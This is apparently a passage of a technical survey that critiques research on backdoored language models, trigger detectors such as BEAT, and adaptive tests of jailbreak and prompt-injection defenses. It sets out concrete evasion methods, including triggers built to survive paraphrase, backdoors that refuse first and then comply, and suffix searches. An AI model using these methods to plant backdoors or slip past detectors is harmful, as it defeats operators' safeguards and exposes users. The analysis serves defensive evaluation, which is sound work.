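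The comparison with the style baseline is less informative. The model barely learned the style trigger at these poisoning rates, so the trigger's variants had little to activate. The judge also has a high false-positive rate by design. It uses a reward model to compare the answers to the triggered and plain prompts, and counts a success if the triggered answer is worse by more than a cutoff. Pathmanathan and colleagues set the cutoff one standard deviation above the average difference for an unpoisoned model. If those differences follow a bell curve, about 16% of an unpoisoned model's answers would count as successes, roughly the style baseline's success rate.

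None of these figures measures how well the triggers survive a paraphrase defense. The variants came from the attacker's own rewriter, which Pathmanathan and colleagues had trained to insert the trigger, and a defender's paraphraser has no such training. The researchers didn't test a paraphraser, random edits or masking as defenses, and none of their three aims rewards surviving a rewrite.

The closest test they ran was round-trip translation through French, Russian and Spanish. The triggers remained effective to some degree, but so did the fixed trigger used for comparison, a short, plain English instruction that a competent translator will return almost unchanged. Translation is evidently a weak test, and passing it doesn't show that the training made the trigger more robust. A better test would paraphrase each rewritten prompt during the rewriter's training and check that the strong model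 still recognizes the trigger afterward.

Pathmanathan and colleagues also tested unlearning, which changes the model instead of the prompt. In their test, a defender who has found some of the triggers attaches them to clean prompts and retrains the model to answer those prompts properly. The backdoor persisted even when the defender knew 1,000 triggers, and it was much harder to remove than the backdoor with a fixed trigger. They describe 1,000 as the number used to poison the model, but they had poisoned 5% of this model's 75,077 examples, or about 3,750, so the defender may have known only about a quarter of the triggers. Either way, an operator who blocks triggers found in old logs shouldn't expect to stop new ones.

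AdvBDGen left out RAP because RAP needs a target label, and nobody can measure exactly how well aligned a chat model's answer is. But the paper used a reward model to calculate attack success rate (ASR), so it could have tested an approximate version of RAP. How AdvBDGen would fare against that version is unknown.

### A trigger that survived paraphrase by accident

A masked diffusion language model starts with an answer made entirely of masks and fills them in over several steps, rather than writing from left to right. It learns to do this by restoring text with missing tokens during training. In *Backdooring Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Cao, Huang and colleagues, May 2026), an attacker who controls the training exploits this process by making the trigger act as a second kind of mask, which the model learns to turn into a fixed text of the attacker's choice.

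On LLaDA-8B-Instruct, an open model of this type, the attack had an ASR of 100%. Cao and colleagues then had a much larger model paraphrase each prompt. The ASR fell only to 94.92%, while the share of clean questions that LLaDA answered acceptably fell from 82.81% to 66.41%. They conclude that the attack is robust to paraphrasing.

The training didn't reward surviving a paraphrase, though. The trigger was an emoji, and in the example Cao and colleagues print, the paraphraser reworded the question but left the emoji in place. The result probably reflects how paraphrasers treat emojis more than any property of the backdoor. An operator could remove this trigger by deleting emojis from prompts, without losing 16 points of answer quality. Other experiments in the paper used ordinary English verbs as triggers, which a paraphraser might well replace with synonyms, but Cao and colleagues report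 the paraphrase test only for the emoji.

An evaluator can distinguish a robust trigger from a lucky one by counting how many paraphrased prompts still contain it and calculating the ASR separately for prompts with and without it. The study's percentages are consistent with a test of 256 prompts, which would mean the attack failed on 13. The paraphraser may have dropped the emoji from those 13 prompts.

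In their other test, Cao and colleagues randomly deleted 5% to 20% of the prompt's tokens. When they deleted less than 10%, the attack success rate mostly stayed above 90%. When they deleted 10% or more, the rate of acceptable answers fell below 70% even for a model with no backdoor, so they call the defense an unfavorable trade-off.

That is a fair judgment of the defense, but any one-token trigger would have done about as well. If the defense deletes 5% of tokens at random, a single token survives 95% of the time; if it deletes 20%, the token survives 80% of the time. Voting over several copies would make the defense worse, as it does for SmoothLLM when most copies still carry the attack. Random deletion should work better against a long trigger that needs all its words, though one might expect the opposite from the usual ranking of triggers by subtlety.

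### Hiding the trigger's internal signature

Some defenses look for unusual activations inside the model instead of examining the text. They rely on a common finding that a backdoored model represents triggered and clean inputs differently, even when it gives them the same label.

Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) showed in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* that a poisoner can suppress this difference in image classifiers without controlling the training. They left the correct labels on some of the images that carried the trigger, so the model had to combine the trigger with the rest of the image. They also used weakened or partial triggers in the poisoned images and saved the full trigger for the attack. The correctly labeled images made the attack less reliable, but the full trigger made up for much of that loss.

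SPECTRE, the best of the four defenses tested, removed at least 96% of the poisoned images from six standard attacks. It removed 7% from one of the paper's two adaptive attacks and none from the other. After the model was retrained on the cleaned data, the two adaptive attacks still had success rates of 69% and 95%.

These defenses screen training data, so the result isn't direct evidence about detectors that check prompts. But it does show that an attacker can poison a model without making its internal features for poisoned and clean inputs separate. Detectors such as DAN, which compares a prompt's internal features with those of clean text, depend on that separation.

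Hu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *DUP*, tested a detector of this kind on text. It measures how far an input's features are from those of clean text and how those features change from layer to layer. The inputs it flags are then used to retrain the model to forget the backdoor. To test the detector adaptively, Hu and colleagues trained backdoors with a penalty that pulled the features of poisoned texts at every layer toward those of clean texts with the target label.

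They ran this on BERT with film reviews and four standard triggers. The table gives the ASR after the whole defense, including the retraining.

| Trigger | Ordinary backdoor | Backdoor trained to hide |
|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 1.6% | 3.5% |
| Fixed sentence | 0.2% | 0% |
| Writing style | 5.8% | 12.3% |
| Sentence structure | 5.5% | 8.4% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that the defense is robust to adaptive attacks. But the table doesn't show how many triggered inputs the detector caught, which an operator needs to know before using it as an input defense. Retraining on a fraction of the triggered texts might be enough to remove the backdoor even if the detector missed the rest. Hu and colleagues also don't give the ASR of the hidden backdoors before the defense. If the penalty had weakened those backdoors, some of the low figures would be due to the penalty rather than the defense.

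The detector already had trouble with two of these triggers before anyone adapted them. On BERT, it missed 32% of the style triggers and 44% of the syntactic ones while rejecting about 6% of clean text. (Their appendix defines the two error rates the other way round, but they set the threshold to reject 5% of clean text, which fits only this reading.)

Hu and colleagues credit the layer-to-layer signal with keeping the defense effective once the distances had shrunk. This is possible, but their other results give it little support. Without adaptation, adding that signal raised the detector's AUROC on BERT by at most about one point. The two signals also aren't independent, because an attacker who matched the features exactly at every layer would match the changes between layers too. The penalty evidently didn't produce an exact match, and they report only one setting for its strength. They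 also didn't try penalizing the layer-to-layer signal directly, as an attacker could.

In backdoored language models, the trigger tends to draw attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs other tokens when processing each one, away from everything else. In *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, Lyu (2025) trained some parts of the model to concentrate attention on the trigger, which made the attacks more effective at almost every poisoning rate. Average attention patterns were still hard to distinguish from those of clean models, so a detector that checks only averages would probably miss this backdoor. A detector that examines each part of the model separately might catch it.

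### The evidence on masking is thin

There is little evidence on triggers built to survive a masking detector. Cao and colleagues' deletion test comes close, but it used a single-token trigger that the defense usually missed. The best available evidence is one theorem and the tests that one detector's designers ran on it themselves.

The theorem concerns MDP, the detector that compares masked copies of a text, and appears in *Defending Pre-trained Language Models as Few-shot Learners against Backdoor Attacks* (2023). Suppose a text has *n* tokens, one of which is the trigger. When the mask covers any other token, the classifier still gives the attacker's label a probability of at least κ⁺, which is above one half. When it covers the trigger, the probability drops to κ⁻ or less, which is below one half. MDP flags the text if its representation varies by more than a threshold γ as the mask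 moves. To avoid detection, the attack must satisfy

$$|h(\kappa^{+}) - h(\kappa^{-})| \le \frac{n}{\sqrt{n-1}}\,\gamma,$$

where *h* measures how far a probability is from a reference value *p*\*. The right-hand side comes from the standard deviation of *n* measurements when *n* − 1 of them are equal and one is different.

The paper describes this as a dilemma for the attacker, who has to choose between an effective trigger and an evasive one. There are at least three ways out:

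- The attacker can write a longer prompt. The limit is 3.3γ for 10 tokens and about 10γ for 100, because one unusual measurement has less effect on the standard deviation when there are more ordinary ones. A fixed threshold therefore gets weaker as prompts get longer.
- The attacker can use more than one trigger token. If any one of two words is enough to activate the backdoor, masking either leaves the other in place, and the representation needn't change at all. This breaks the assumption that masking the trigger restores the normal answer.
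- The two probabilities can lie on opposite sides of the reference. If *p*\* is 0.5, *h* has the same value at 0.1 and 0.9, so a highly effective attack would produce no variation relative to that reference. Comparing the text with several different references should reduce this problem.

The theorem also covers only classifiers. It supports the idea that a single decisive word is hard to hide from masking, but it doesn't support extending that idea to every effective trigger.

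*Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (November 2026) proposes UNMASK, a detector that masks one prompt token at a time, and tests it against adaptive attacks. The paper describes two ways a trigger might evade detection. A trigger of several tokens could do so because the rest of it stays in the prompt while UNMASK masks one token. A common word could also work as a trigger, since UNMASK's score gives little weight to a token that the model could have predicted from its context. The strongest attack targets this score. Across four retrained models, UNMASK's AUROC stayed at 97% or higher.

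This is the most relevant result on masking so far, and it favors the defender, but the test was narrow. The four models shared a one-word trigger, and each setting used 100 triggered and 100 clean inputs. Nobody has run an AdvBDGen trigger through a masking detector, although one would expect a trigger spread over a whole prompt to defeat a defense that hides one token at a time.

### What a robust trigger costs the attacker

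Measurements by Pathmanathan and colleagues suggest that their varied triggers are less effective than fixed ones, at least at low poisoning rates, although the researchers describe them as just as effective. The table gives ASRs before and after further safety training, which a developer might apply to any fine-tuned model.

| Data poisoned | Fixed trigger | AdvBDGen | Fixed, after safety training | AdvBDGen, after safety training |
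|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 29% | 26% | 22% |
| 3% | 58% | 46% | 37% | 35% |
| 4% | 61% | 49% | 43% | 35% |
| 5% | 63% | 57% | 44% | 47% |

AdvBDGen had to poison 5% of the data to do about as well as the fixed trigger did at 3%. With GPT-4 as the judge, the gap was smaller at 3% (46% for AdvBDGen against 52% for the fixed trigger) but larger at 5% (53% against 64%). Safety training mostly closed the gap by weakening the fixed trigger more. After that training, neither backdoor at the lowest poisoning rate scored far above the roughly 16% that an unpoisoned model would get from the reward-model judge.

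Hiding a backdoor's internal signature can also make it less reliable. As Qi, Xie and colleagues strengthened the hiding in one of their attacks, the share of poisoned images that SPECTRE caught fell from 67% to 7% and then to zero. The attack's ASR before any defense also fell, from 89% to 77% and eventually to 57%. Adding much more poison didn't help, because the model then learned a strong signal for the trigger and the defenses could find it again. Their other attack lost almost no ASR, reaching 97.5%, so the drop in ASR depends heavily on the trigger.

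*Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) found a worse tradeoff for the attacker. The detector tracks how the model attends to the token that marks the end of the prompt, and the adaptive attacker tried to plant a backdoor without disturbing that attention. The ASR fell from 80% to 56%, while the AUROCs of the detector's two versions fell by only three to four points. The paper tested only one attempt at hiding the backdoor, so an attacker who tried several might find a better tradeoff.

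Some attacks need less poisoned data but more access to the training process. In Cao and colleagues' pretraining experiments, ordinary data poisoning had an ASR of 0% to 9% when 0.1% of the data was poisoned, compared with 79% to 100% for their method. The ordinary method reached 86% to 98% when 2.5% of the data was poisoned. But Cao and colleagues' attacker has to control the training, as does the attacker in Hu and colleagues' adaptive test. This is realistic for someone who publishes a finished model, but not for someone who can only insert documents or ratings into another developer's data.

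A trigger that tolerates rewording is also easier to activate by accident. In one version of Pathmanathan and colleagues' attack, the trigger is an informal question asked on someone else's behalf, which ordinary users often write. To make the trigger more specific, they added prompts rewritten in a contrasting style, with correct labels, to the training data. With too few of these, the model didn't learn to distinguish the two styles. The researchers don't report how often ordinary traffic would activate the backdoor.

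How much accidental activation matters depends on what the backdoor does. If it only switches off refusal, a user who activates it with a harmless question gets a normal answer and notices nothing. If it produces a fixed text, as in Cao and colleagues' attack, every accidental activation is visible. They report no false activations, but they measured this on prompts without the trigger, so the figure doesn't cover users who happen to type the trigger emoji.

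An auditor who doesn't know the trigger for a backdoor that switches off refusal can still try to activate it by making the same harmful requests in many styles and comparing the refusal rates. This would almost never find a trigger that is a random string, but it has a much better chance of finding one that thousands of different phrasings can activate.

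## A worked case: six adaptive attacks on one trigger detector

BEAT, the trigger detector from Yi and colleagues, checks every prompt for signs that the prompt switches off the model's refusals. Its designers ran six adaptive attacks on it, which is unusually thorough. Two defeated the detector completely, and the designers had a reply to each. Later tests by other researchers provide independent evidence on how well the detector and one of those replies hold up.

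### How BEAT works

The operator first picks a probe, a harmful request that the model reliably refuses. When a user's prompt arrives, BEAT adds it to the end of the probe, has the model answer the combined text several times, and compares the answers with those the model gives to the probe alone. The model still refuses if the user's prompt is ordinary, but if the prompt contains a trigger, the trigger disables refusal and the model starts to comply with the probe.

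Safety-trained models usually refuse in their opening words, so BEAT needs only the start of each answer. Yi and colleagues sampled ten answers and kept ten words of each. A small language model turns each opening into a vector that represents its meaning. BEAT then computes the earth mover's distance between the two sets of answers. With *K* answers in each set, this means pairing the answers *Y* to the probe alone with the answers *Y*′ to the combined text so that the average distance within a pair is as small as possible:

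$$D(x) = \min_{\pi}\;\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} d\big(Y_i,\,Y'_{\pi(i)}\big).$$

Here *π* is the pairing and *d* is the cosine distance between two vectors. BEAT flags the prompt *x* if *D*(*x*) exceeds a threshold.

Suppose the model always gives nearly the same refusal to the probe, and a compliant opening is at a distance of 0.8 from that refusal. If attaching a harmless question makes the model comply in one answer out of ten, *D* is 0.08. If attaching a prompt with a trigger makes it comply in eight answers out of ten, *D* is 0.64.

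BEAT suits backdoors that switch off refusal, whose output varies with what the attacker asks for. The operator supplies a request, called the probe, and knows how the model should respond to it, whatever the user wrote. The probe has to be harmful because a trigger of this kind doesn't change the answer to a harmless question. The model also has to refuse the probe consistently, since a trigger can't remove a refusal that wasn't there. BEAT works without assumptions about what the trigger looks like and needs only the model's text output, but it can't detect a backdoor that doesn't affect refusals.

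### Results on fixed attacks

Yi and colleagues planted three triggers (a word, a phrase and a long passage) in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5. They also used five released models with backdoors from poisoned human feedback. BEAT's average AUROC was above 99.6%, and at a false positive rate of 5% it caught every triggered prompt in every setting. None of the three older detectors they tested, including ONION, had an average AUROC above 90%. When they set BEAT's threshold on one batch of prompts and applied it to another, the false positive rate was 5% to 8%.

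They then made the backdoors somewhat harder to detect. Using fewer poisoned examples weakened the backdoor but left BEAT's AUROC above 99%. A syntactic trigger lowered the AUROC to 93.7%, or 96.5% when BEAT averaged its score over three probes. They had expected this trigger to be harder to detect, because attaching a prompt to the probe can disturb the sentence structure that activates the backdoor.

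### Jailbreaks as natural triggers

Because Yi and colleagues regard universal jailbreak suffixes as natural triggers, they also tested whether BEAT detects jailbreaks. They used Vicuna-7B and included only attacks that worked when the model had no defense.

| Attack | AUROC | Share of attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, one suffix for many requests | 96.95% | 84.72% |
| GCG, a separate suffix for each request | 90.97% | 54.74% |
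| Template with examples of answered harmful requests | 98.82% | 95.92% |

(They give the average AUROC as over 96%, but these three figures average 95.6%.)

Universal suffixes are easier to catch because they also work on the probe. BEAT leaves the suffix at the end of the combined text, just before the answer, where Ben-Tov and colleagues found that universal suffixes have their effect. A suffix optimized for one request may do nothing to the probe, in which case the model refuses it as usual and BEAT misses the attack. BEAT's AUROC on these working attacks was 90.97%, yet 45% of them got through without any adaptation. If each suffix had an independent 45% chance of getting through, an attacker who tried three on the same request would succeed at least once 84% of the time.

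Yi and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might optimize a jailbreak against a model already running BEAT, and might succeed, but they leave this outside their scope. This is a serious omission, because jailbreakers normally attack a running system. An adaptive attacker needs a prompt that gets an answer to one request while the model goes on refusing others. Prompt-specific suffixes already do this fairly often by accident, and a role-play written around a single request might too. The jailbreak results therefore show that BEAT catches many fixed attacks, especially reusable ones, but they don't measure how it performs against an attacker who is trying to avoid it. The six adaptive tests don't fill this gap, since they all start from a backdoored model.

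### The six attacks and what they target

For the six tests, Yi and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B with a one-word trigger, on which BEAT's ordinary AUROC was 99.84%.

| What the attacker does | Premise under attack | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Trains the model to refuse the operator's probe despite the trigger | The probe is secret | 42.58% |
| Limits the trigger to one class of harmful requests | A trigger that unlocks one request unlocks the probe | 99.69% |
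| Penalizes changes in the model's output during training | A working backdoor changes the output noticeably | 79.95% at the strongest setting |
| Splits the harmful answer over two turns | The harm is visible in a single answer | 99.86% |
| Trains the model to refuse first and comply afterward | The opening words show whether the model refuses | 47.41%, or 96.08% with longer samples |
| Tells the model in the prompt to open with a refusal | The attacker can't dictate the opening words | 88.56% |

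They report the ASR only for the third attack, so readers can't tell how well the other modified backdoors worked. They also give AUROCs but no detection rates, and a detector with a high AUROC can still miss most triggered prompts at a low false positive rate. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, ran BEAT on backdoored classifiers, a use its designers never intended. In one case the AUROC was 92.6%, but BEAT caught only 1% of the triggered prompts at a false positive rate of 5%.

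### Is a secret probe a fair defense?

Training against the known probe pushed BEAT's AUROC slightly below chance. Yi and colleagues reply that this attack is unrealistic, because the number of possible probes is effectively infinite and the operator can keep the probe secret and change it at random.

A secret probe is a fair defense in principle, because the operator can easily replace it. But a test should still assume that the attacker knows how the operator chooses probes, and Yi and colleagues didn't test such an attacker. They also didn't report the simplest check, which is to take the model trained against one probe and measure the AUROC again with a different probe.

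A stronger test would train the backdoor against many probes and evaluate it on new ones. In these experiments, BEAT's probe came from a pool of ten requests from the public AdvBench list, so an attacker could easily gather similar ones. The model might learn to ignore the trigger whenever a prompt contains a second, unrelated harmful request. If so, changing the probe wouldn't help the defender. The drop in AUROC with the syntactic trigger is weak evidence that attaching a prompt to a probe can keep a backdoor from activating, even without training for that behavior.

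The attacker might also see the probe directly. In Yi and colleagues' threat model, the attacker publishes a backdoored model that others can use only through an online service. An attacker who also runs that service receives every text BEAT sends to the model, with the probe at the beginning. The probe stays secret only if someone else hosts the model and keeps the queries private.

### Three attacks that didn't test much

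Yi and colleagues tested a trigger limited to one class of requests, which they defined by a code word instead of a subject. They added the code word to half of the harmful training requests and trained the trigger to work only on those. An attacker's prompt then contains both the trigger and the code word, and so does the combined text that BEAT sends to the model, so the backdoor activates for the probe as usual. The AUROC of 99.69% is therefore, in effect, a result for a trigger made of two words, and it doesn't show what would happen with a backdoor limited to one subject. Such a backdoor ought to be a good attack, because if it works only for requests about fraud and the probe is about weapons, the model might refuse the probe even with the trigger present.

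The penalty on output changes produced what looks like a dilemma for the attacker:

| Weight of the penalty | ASR | BEAT's AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 60% | 99.69% |
| Second | 27% | 98.70% |
| Third | 20% | 92.73% |
| Strongest | 15% | 79.95% |

The adaptive attack that Yi and colleagues tested against BEAT may have done poorly because of its training objective rather than the strength of the defense. They conclude that an attacker can evade BEAT only by giving up most of the backdoor's effect. But their penalty applies to the triggered requests themselves, pulling the model's answers toward those of a clean model, which refuses. The model is therefore trained both to comply with and to refuse the same prompts, so a stronger penalty was bound to lower the ASR. BEAT examines only the answers the model gives when a probe precedes those prompts. A penalty on those answers would have left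 intact the backdoor's effect on the attacker's actual request.

Splitting the harmful answer over two turns had no effect because, as Yi and colleagues correctly explain, BEAT measures whether the model stops refusing, not how harmful its answer is. Anyone who understood the detector could have predicted this result, so surviving the attack is no further evidence that BEAT is robust. A more useful test would have put the trigger in an earlier turn to see whether BEAT misses it when checking only the latest message.

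### Refusing first and complying later

In the fifth attack, the backdoored model begins with a stock refusal and then gives the harmful answer. BEAT read only the first ten words, which look normal, and its AUROC fell to 47.41%. When Yi and colleagues had it read 50 words, the AUROC recovered to 96.08%. They concluded that BEAT resists this attack if the operator samples longer answers.

The attacker had no chance to respond to the patch, for example by training a longer refusal, so the patched version was tested only against the attack that had prompted the patch. The operator does have the advantage of choosing the sample length after the poisoner has fixed the length of the refusal during training. If longer samples worked just as well, the operator could choose one longer than any plausible refusal.

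Yi and colleagues had already found, though, that BEAT's AUROC on ordinary backdoors gradually declined when samples were longer than ten words, because refusals differ in the reasons they give. In one of their examples, GPT-3.5 also answers the user's harmless question after refusing the probe, so a long enough sample would differ from the usual refusal even without a trigger.

Amgain, Paria and colleagues (2026) ran the missing experiment in *How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?*, comparing two versions of their backdoor, one that complies immediately and one that refuses for the first 32 tokens. The backdoor needs a compromised chip as well as an altered model, but this doesn't affect BEAT, which uses only the text. The table gives the share of triggered prompts that BEAT detected at a false positive rate of 5%.

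| Tokens sampled | Llama 2 7B, immediate | Llama 2 7B, delayed | Qwen2.5 3B, immediate | Qwen2.5 3B, delayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93% | 9% | 97% | 5% |
| 32 | 56% | 6% | 47% | 7% |
| 64 | 76% | 12% | 60% | 10% |
| 128 | 61% | 10% | 66% | 12% |

BEAT caught almost none of the delayed attacks at any sample length, and its AUROC on them never exceeded 0.61. A 128-token sample includes 96 tokens from after the delay, so it was long enough to include the harmful part. Longer samples also made BEAT much worse at catching the immediate version. The 96.08% figure may be accurate for the one backdoor that Yi and colleagues tested, but it doesn't support their general claim that longer sampling solves the problem.

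Zhang and colleagues also tested BEAT on a backdoor that makes the model refuse before it complies. At a false positive rate of 5%, BEAT detected none of the triggered prompts with samples of 10, 15 or 20 tokens. This is weaker evidence, because 20 tokens reached only slightly past the refusal and they didn't test samples of 50. Lengthening the samples to 20 tokens also had a drawback, because on a model with no backdoor, BEAT then flagged 5% of the triggered prompts in one test set and 17% in another.

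The sixth attack puts an instruction in the prompt to get the same refusal without special training. It lowered the AUROC to 88.56%, and Yi and colleagues call the effect limited because the model didn't always obey. But 88.56% is lower than the AUROC for prompt-specific suffixes, nearly half of which got through. Yi and colleagues don't report trying to improve the instruction, although rewording a prompt takes an attacker very little effort. Their attacker also controls the model's training and could train it to obey that instruction reliably.

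### Later tests on ordinary backdoors

A backdoor that makes the model comply from its first word should be the easiest kind for BEAT to detect, and several independent results confirm that BEAT can detect it well. Amgain and colleagues caught 93% to 97% of immediate attacks with ten-token samples. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) studied a backdoor that stays dormant until someone merges the model with others. BEAT's AUROC was near 50% before merging, when there was no active backdoor to find, and above 94% afterward. An operator should therefore run BEAT on the model that users will reach rather than on its components.

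BEAT did much worse in other tests. Zhang and colleagues planted an ordinary fine-tuned backdoor in Llama 3.1 8B, and BEAT caught 22% of triggered prompts on AdvBench and none on a second set of harmful requests. For a long trigger the rates were 32% and 3%, although Yi and colleagues had reported 100% on both sets with the same model and type of trigger. On two older backdoored models released by other researchers, BEAT caught 98% and 100% on AdvBench but 0% and 5% on the second set. Such a large difference on the same model suggests that the detector is very sensitive to some detail of the setup, perhaps the probe or the threshold. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) also found wide variation between models. At a false positive rate of 10%, BEAT caught anywhere from none to all of the triggered prompts.

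Li and colleagues tested BEAT on five models of one to four billion parameters whose backdoors were meant to switch off refusal. BEAT's best AUROC was 74.44%, and it never caught more than 2% of triggered prompts at a false positive rate of 5%. Two of the five models are poor tests. One complied with nearly all harmful requests even without the trigger, so the trigger had little refusal to switch off, and the other's backdoor worked less than 10% of the time.

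The other three are harder to dismiss. On two of them, the AUROC was 4% and 10%, so BEAT consistently ranked triggered prompts as less suspicious than clean ones. Li and colleagues attribute this to the original models' lack of safety training. Yet in their other experiments with the same backdoor, these two models refused at least 88% of harmful requests without the trigger and complied with 62% to 74% of those with it, which is the behavior BEAT is supposed to detect. The third, which produced the 74.44%, was a fair test because the model had been through safety training and its backdoor worked at least 80% of the time with the trigger and never without it.

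BEAT's central idea is sound for backdoors that switch off refusal immediately, but its near-perfect published results don't carry over reliably to other models, and delayed compliance defeats it. An operator can measure the false positive rate on ordinary traffic, but can't measure the detection rate without knowing a trigger. One solution is to plant a test backdoor in a private copy of the model and check whether BEAT finds it, but this requires fine-tuning the model. BEAT was designed for operators who can only send text to someone else's service, and they often can't fine-tune the model.

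## Judge whether an adaptive test was strong enough

A low ASR in an adaptive test can mean that the defense is strong or that the attack was weak. Readers can learn little from three of the six attacks on BEAT, for instance, because of how BEAT's designers set them up. Nasr and colleagues write that no experiment can prove a defense robust. Researchers can only try to break it and fail, and their failure is better evidence of robustness the harder they tried.

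Sample size is the easiest thing to check. If an attack fails on all 50 prompts in a test, its true success rate could still be almost 6%, because an attack with that rate would fail on all 50 about 5% of the time. This limit applies only to the attack tested, and untested attacks are usually a larger source of uncertainty.

### Twelve defenses retested

Nasr and colleagues (October 2025; USENIX Security 2026) retested twelve published defenses, choosing for each the attack they thought most likely to break it. They tested ten of the twelve on prompt injection and only two on jailbreaks.

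All their attacks follow the same loop. The attacker proposes some candidate texts, scores them against the defended system, selects the promising ones and updates the search. Four kinds of attacker ran this loop:

- The gradient attacker used ordinary GCG, and only against one defense.
- The reinforcement-learning attacker was a language model that wrote attacks. It had five tries per session and saw the system's output and a score after each. Training then reinforced whatever had scored well.
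- The search attacker kept a pool of candidates and had a language model rewrite them in light of the system's output and a critic model's score. It could make up to 800 queries per scenario.
- The human attackers were over 500 people in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

The defenses fall into four types. Prompting defenses add instructions or markers around untrusted text, and training defenses fine-tune the model on known attacks. Filters are separate classifiers that block suspicious text. Secret-knowledge defenses rely on something the attacker isn't supposed to know, such as a hidden key that the model must repeat.

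| Type | Defense | Attacker | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting | Search | 99% |
| Prompting | Prompt Sandwiching | Search | 95% |
| Prompting | RPO | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| Training | StruQ | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| Training | MetaSecAlign | Search | 96% |
| Filter | Protect AI | Search | 90% |
| Filter | PromptGuard | Search | 94% |
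| Filter | Model Armor | Search | 90% |
| Filter | PIGuard | Search | 71% |
| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel | Reinforcement learning | Over 80% (accuracy on the attacker's task) |
| Secret knowledge | MELON | Search | 95% |

Most of the original papers reported attack success rates near zero. The fixed attacks that come with AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents with tools such as email, succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% against MetaSecAlign.

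The attack succeeded 71% of the time against PIGuard, less often than against the other filters. Overblocking can't fully explain this difference. PIGuard cut the agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks from 74% to 39%, but the Protect AI filter also cut it to 39%, and the attack still succeeded against that filter 90% of the time.

The figures for the filters come from an agent built on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They were lower on GPT-5 Mini, where the search attack succeeded 75% of the time with no defense and between 47% and 81% with one. Nasr and colleagues expect that more attempts would break GPT-5 Mini too, but they didn't test this. AgentDojo's fixed attack never worked on that model, even with no defense, so any defense tested against it would have gotten a perfect score.

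On the 29 scenarios that the search program and the competitors both attempted, the program succeeded in 69% and the competitors together succeeded in all of them. The comparison favors the humans, because many people tried each scenario while the program ran only once. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the program. One skilled person was therefore about as effective as the program, and the rest of the humans' advantage came from having many people try.

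None of the twelve defenses is a perplexity filter, a smoothing defense or a paraphraser, so these ASRs don't transfer to the defenses in the earlier sections. But many of those earlier defenses were also tested only against fixed or lightly adapted attacks, so there is the same reason to distrust their original results.

### Signs of a weak test

The most obvious sign of a weak test is a standard attack rerun unchanged. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) notes that the designers of several defenses had tested them against a gradient search for suffixes with no constraint on fluency. It retests the defenses with a fluent search that optimizes against the quantity each one computes. The paper reports that one defense took too much compute to attack adaptively. This is good practice, since "not tested adaptively" is more informative than a low ASR from an attack that had no chance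 of succeeding.

A test is also weak if its gradients carry no information about the defended system. Robey and colleagues' attack on a differentiable stand-in for SmoothLLM may have had this problem. A random search with the same number of queries is a useful control. If it does as well as the gradient attack, the gradients aren't helping.

Random search can be a very strong attack. In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (2025), Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion started from a handwritten template, sometimes adjusted to the target model, and used random search to optimize a suffix. GPT-4 judged the attack successful for every request they tried on Llama-3-8B, GPT-4o and ten other models, all from 2024 or earlier.

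One of those models, R2D2, shows why testing with one family of attacks isn't enough. Its developers had trained it to resist GCG, so testing it only with GCG and its variants would have made it look safe. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that it was very sensitive to prompts containing worked examples, and they reached 100% ASR on it. The Claude models of the time didn't reveal token probabilities, which ruled out the random search. The team still broke each of them, either by reusing attacks developed on other models or by writing the opening of the model's answer for it.

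(The same search also finds backdoor triggers. Andriushchenko and colleagues won a competition to recover trigger strings from poisoned models, but for that they had to restrict the search to a smaller set of tokens.)

An unreliable judge can make the ASR too high or too low. Counting every answer that isn't a refusal as a success inflates it. Rando and colleagues point out that a strong attack may also cause the judge to label a harmful answer harmless, which makes the defense look stronger than it is. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared judge models with human labels and found that judges that scored well on ordinary harmful text could become unreliable on attacked models' output, which is sometimes distorted.

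The problem gets worse when the attack optimizes the judge's score. In one of Nasr and colleagues' experiments on StruQ, the attacker could choose both the prompt and the phrase the model was supposed to output. The attacker learned to repeat a string many times, because language models tend to continue repetitions. This earned a high score but revealed nothing about the defense. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked their successful attacks by hand. Before trusting a low ASR, an evaluator also has to read a sample of the failures, because the judge may have scored some successful attacks as failures.

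### Attempts and feedback

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

An attack that works 1% of the time has a 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99.3%, chance of succeeding at least once in 500 independent attempts. With only one attempt per request, the reported ASR for the same attack and defense would be 1%.

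The calculation assumes that attempts succeed independently. If instead one request in a hundred always works and the other 99 never do, the ASR is 1% after one attempt and still 1% after 500. Real attacks fall between these extremes, so an evaluator has to run the repeated attempts and measure how the ASR grows. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, recommends fixing the numbers of attempts in advance and reporting results at each.

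Nasr and colleagues' competition shows that a low success rate per attempt can make a defense look stronger than it is. In one scenario, 0.4% of submissions succeeded against a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro with MELON, compared with 11.1% without it. At a rate of 0.4%, 500 independent attempts would have an 87% chance of at least one success, and the competitors eventually beat every challenge.

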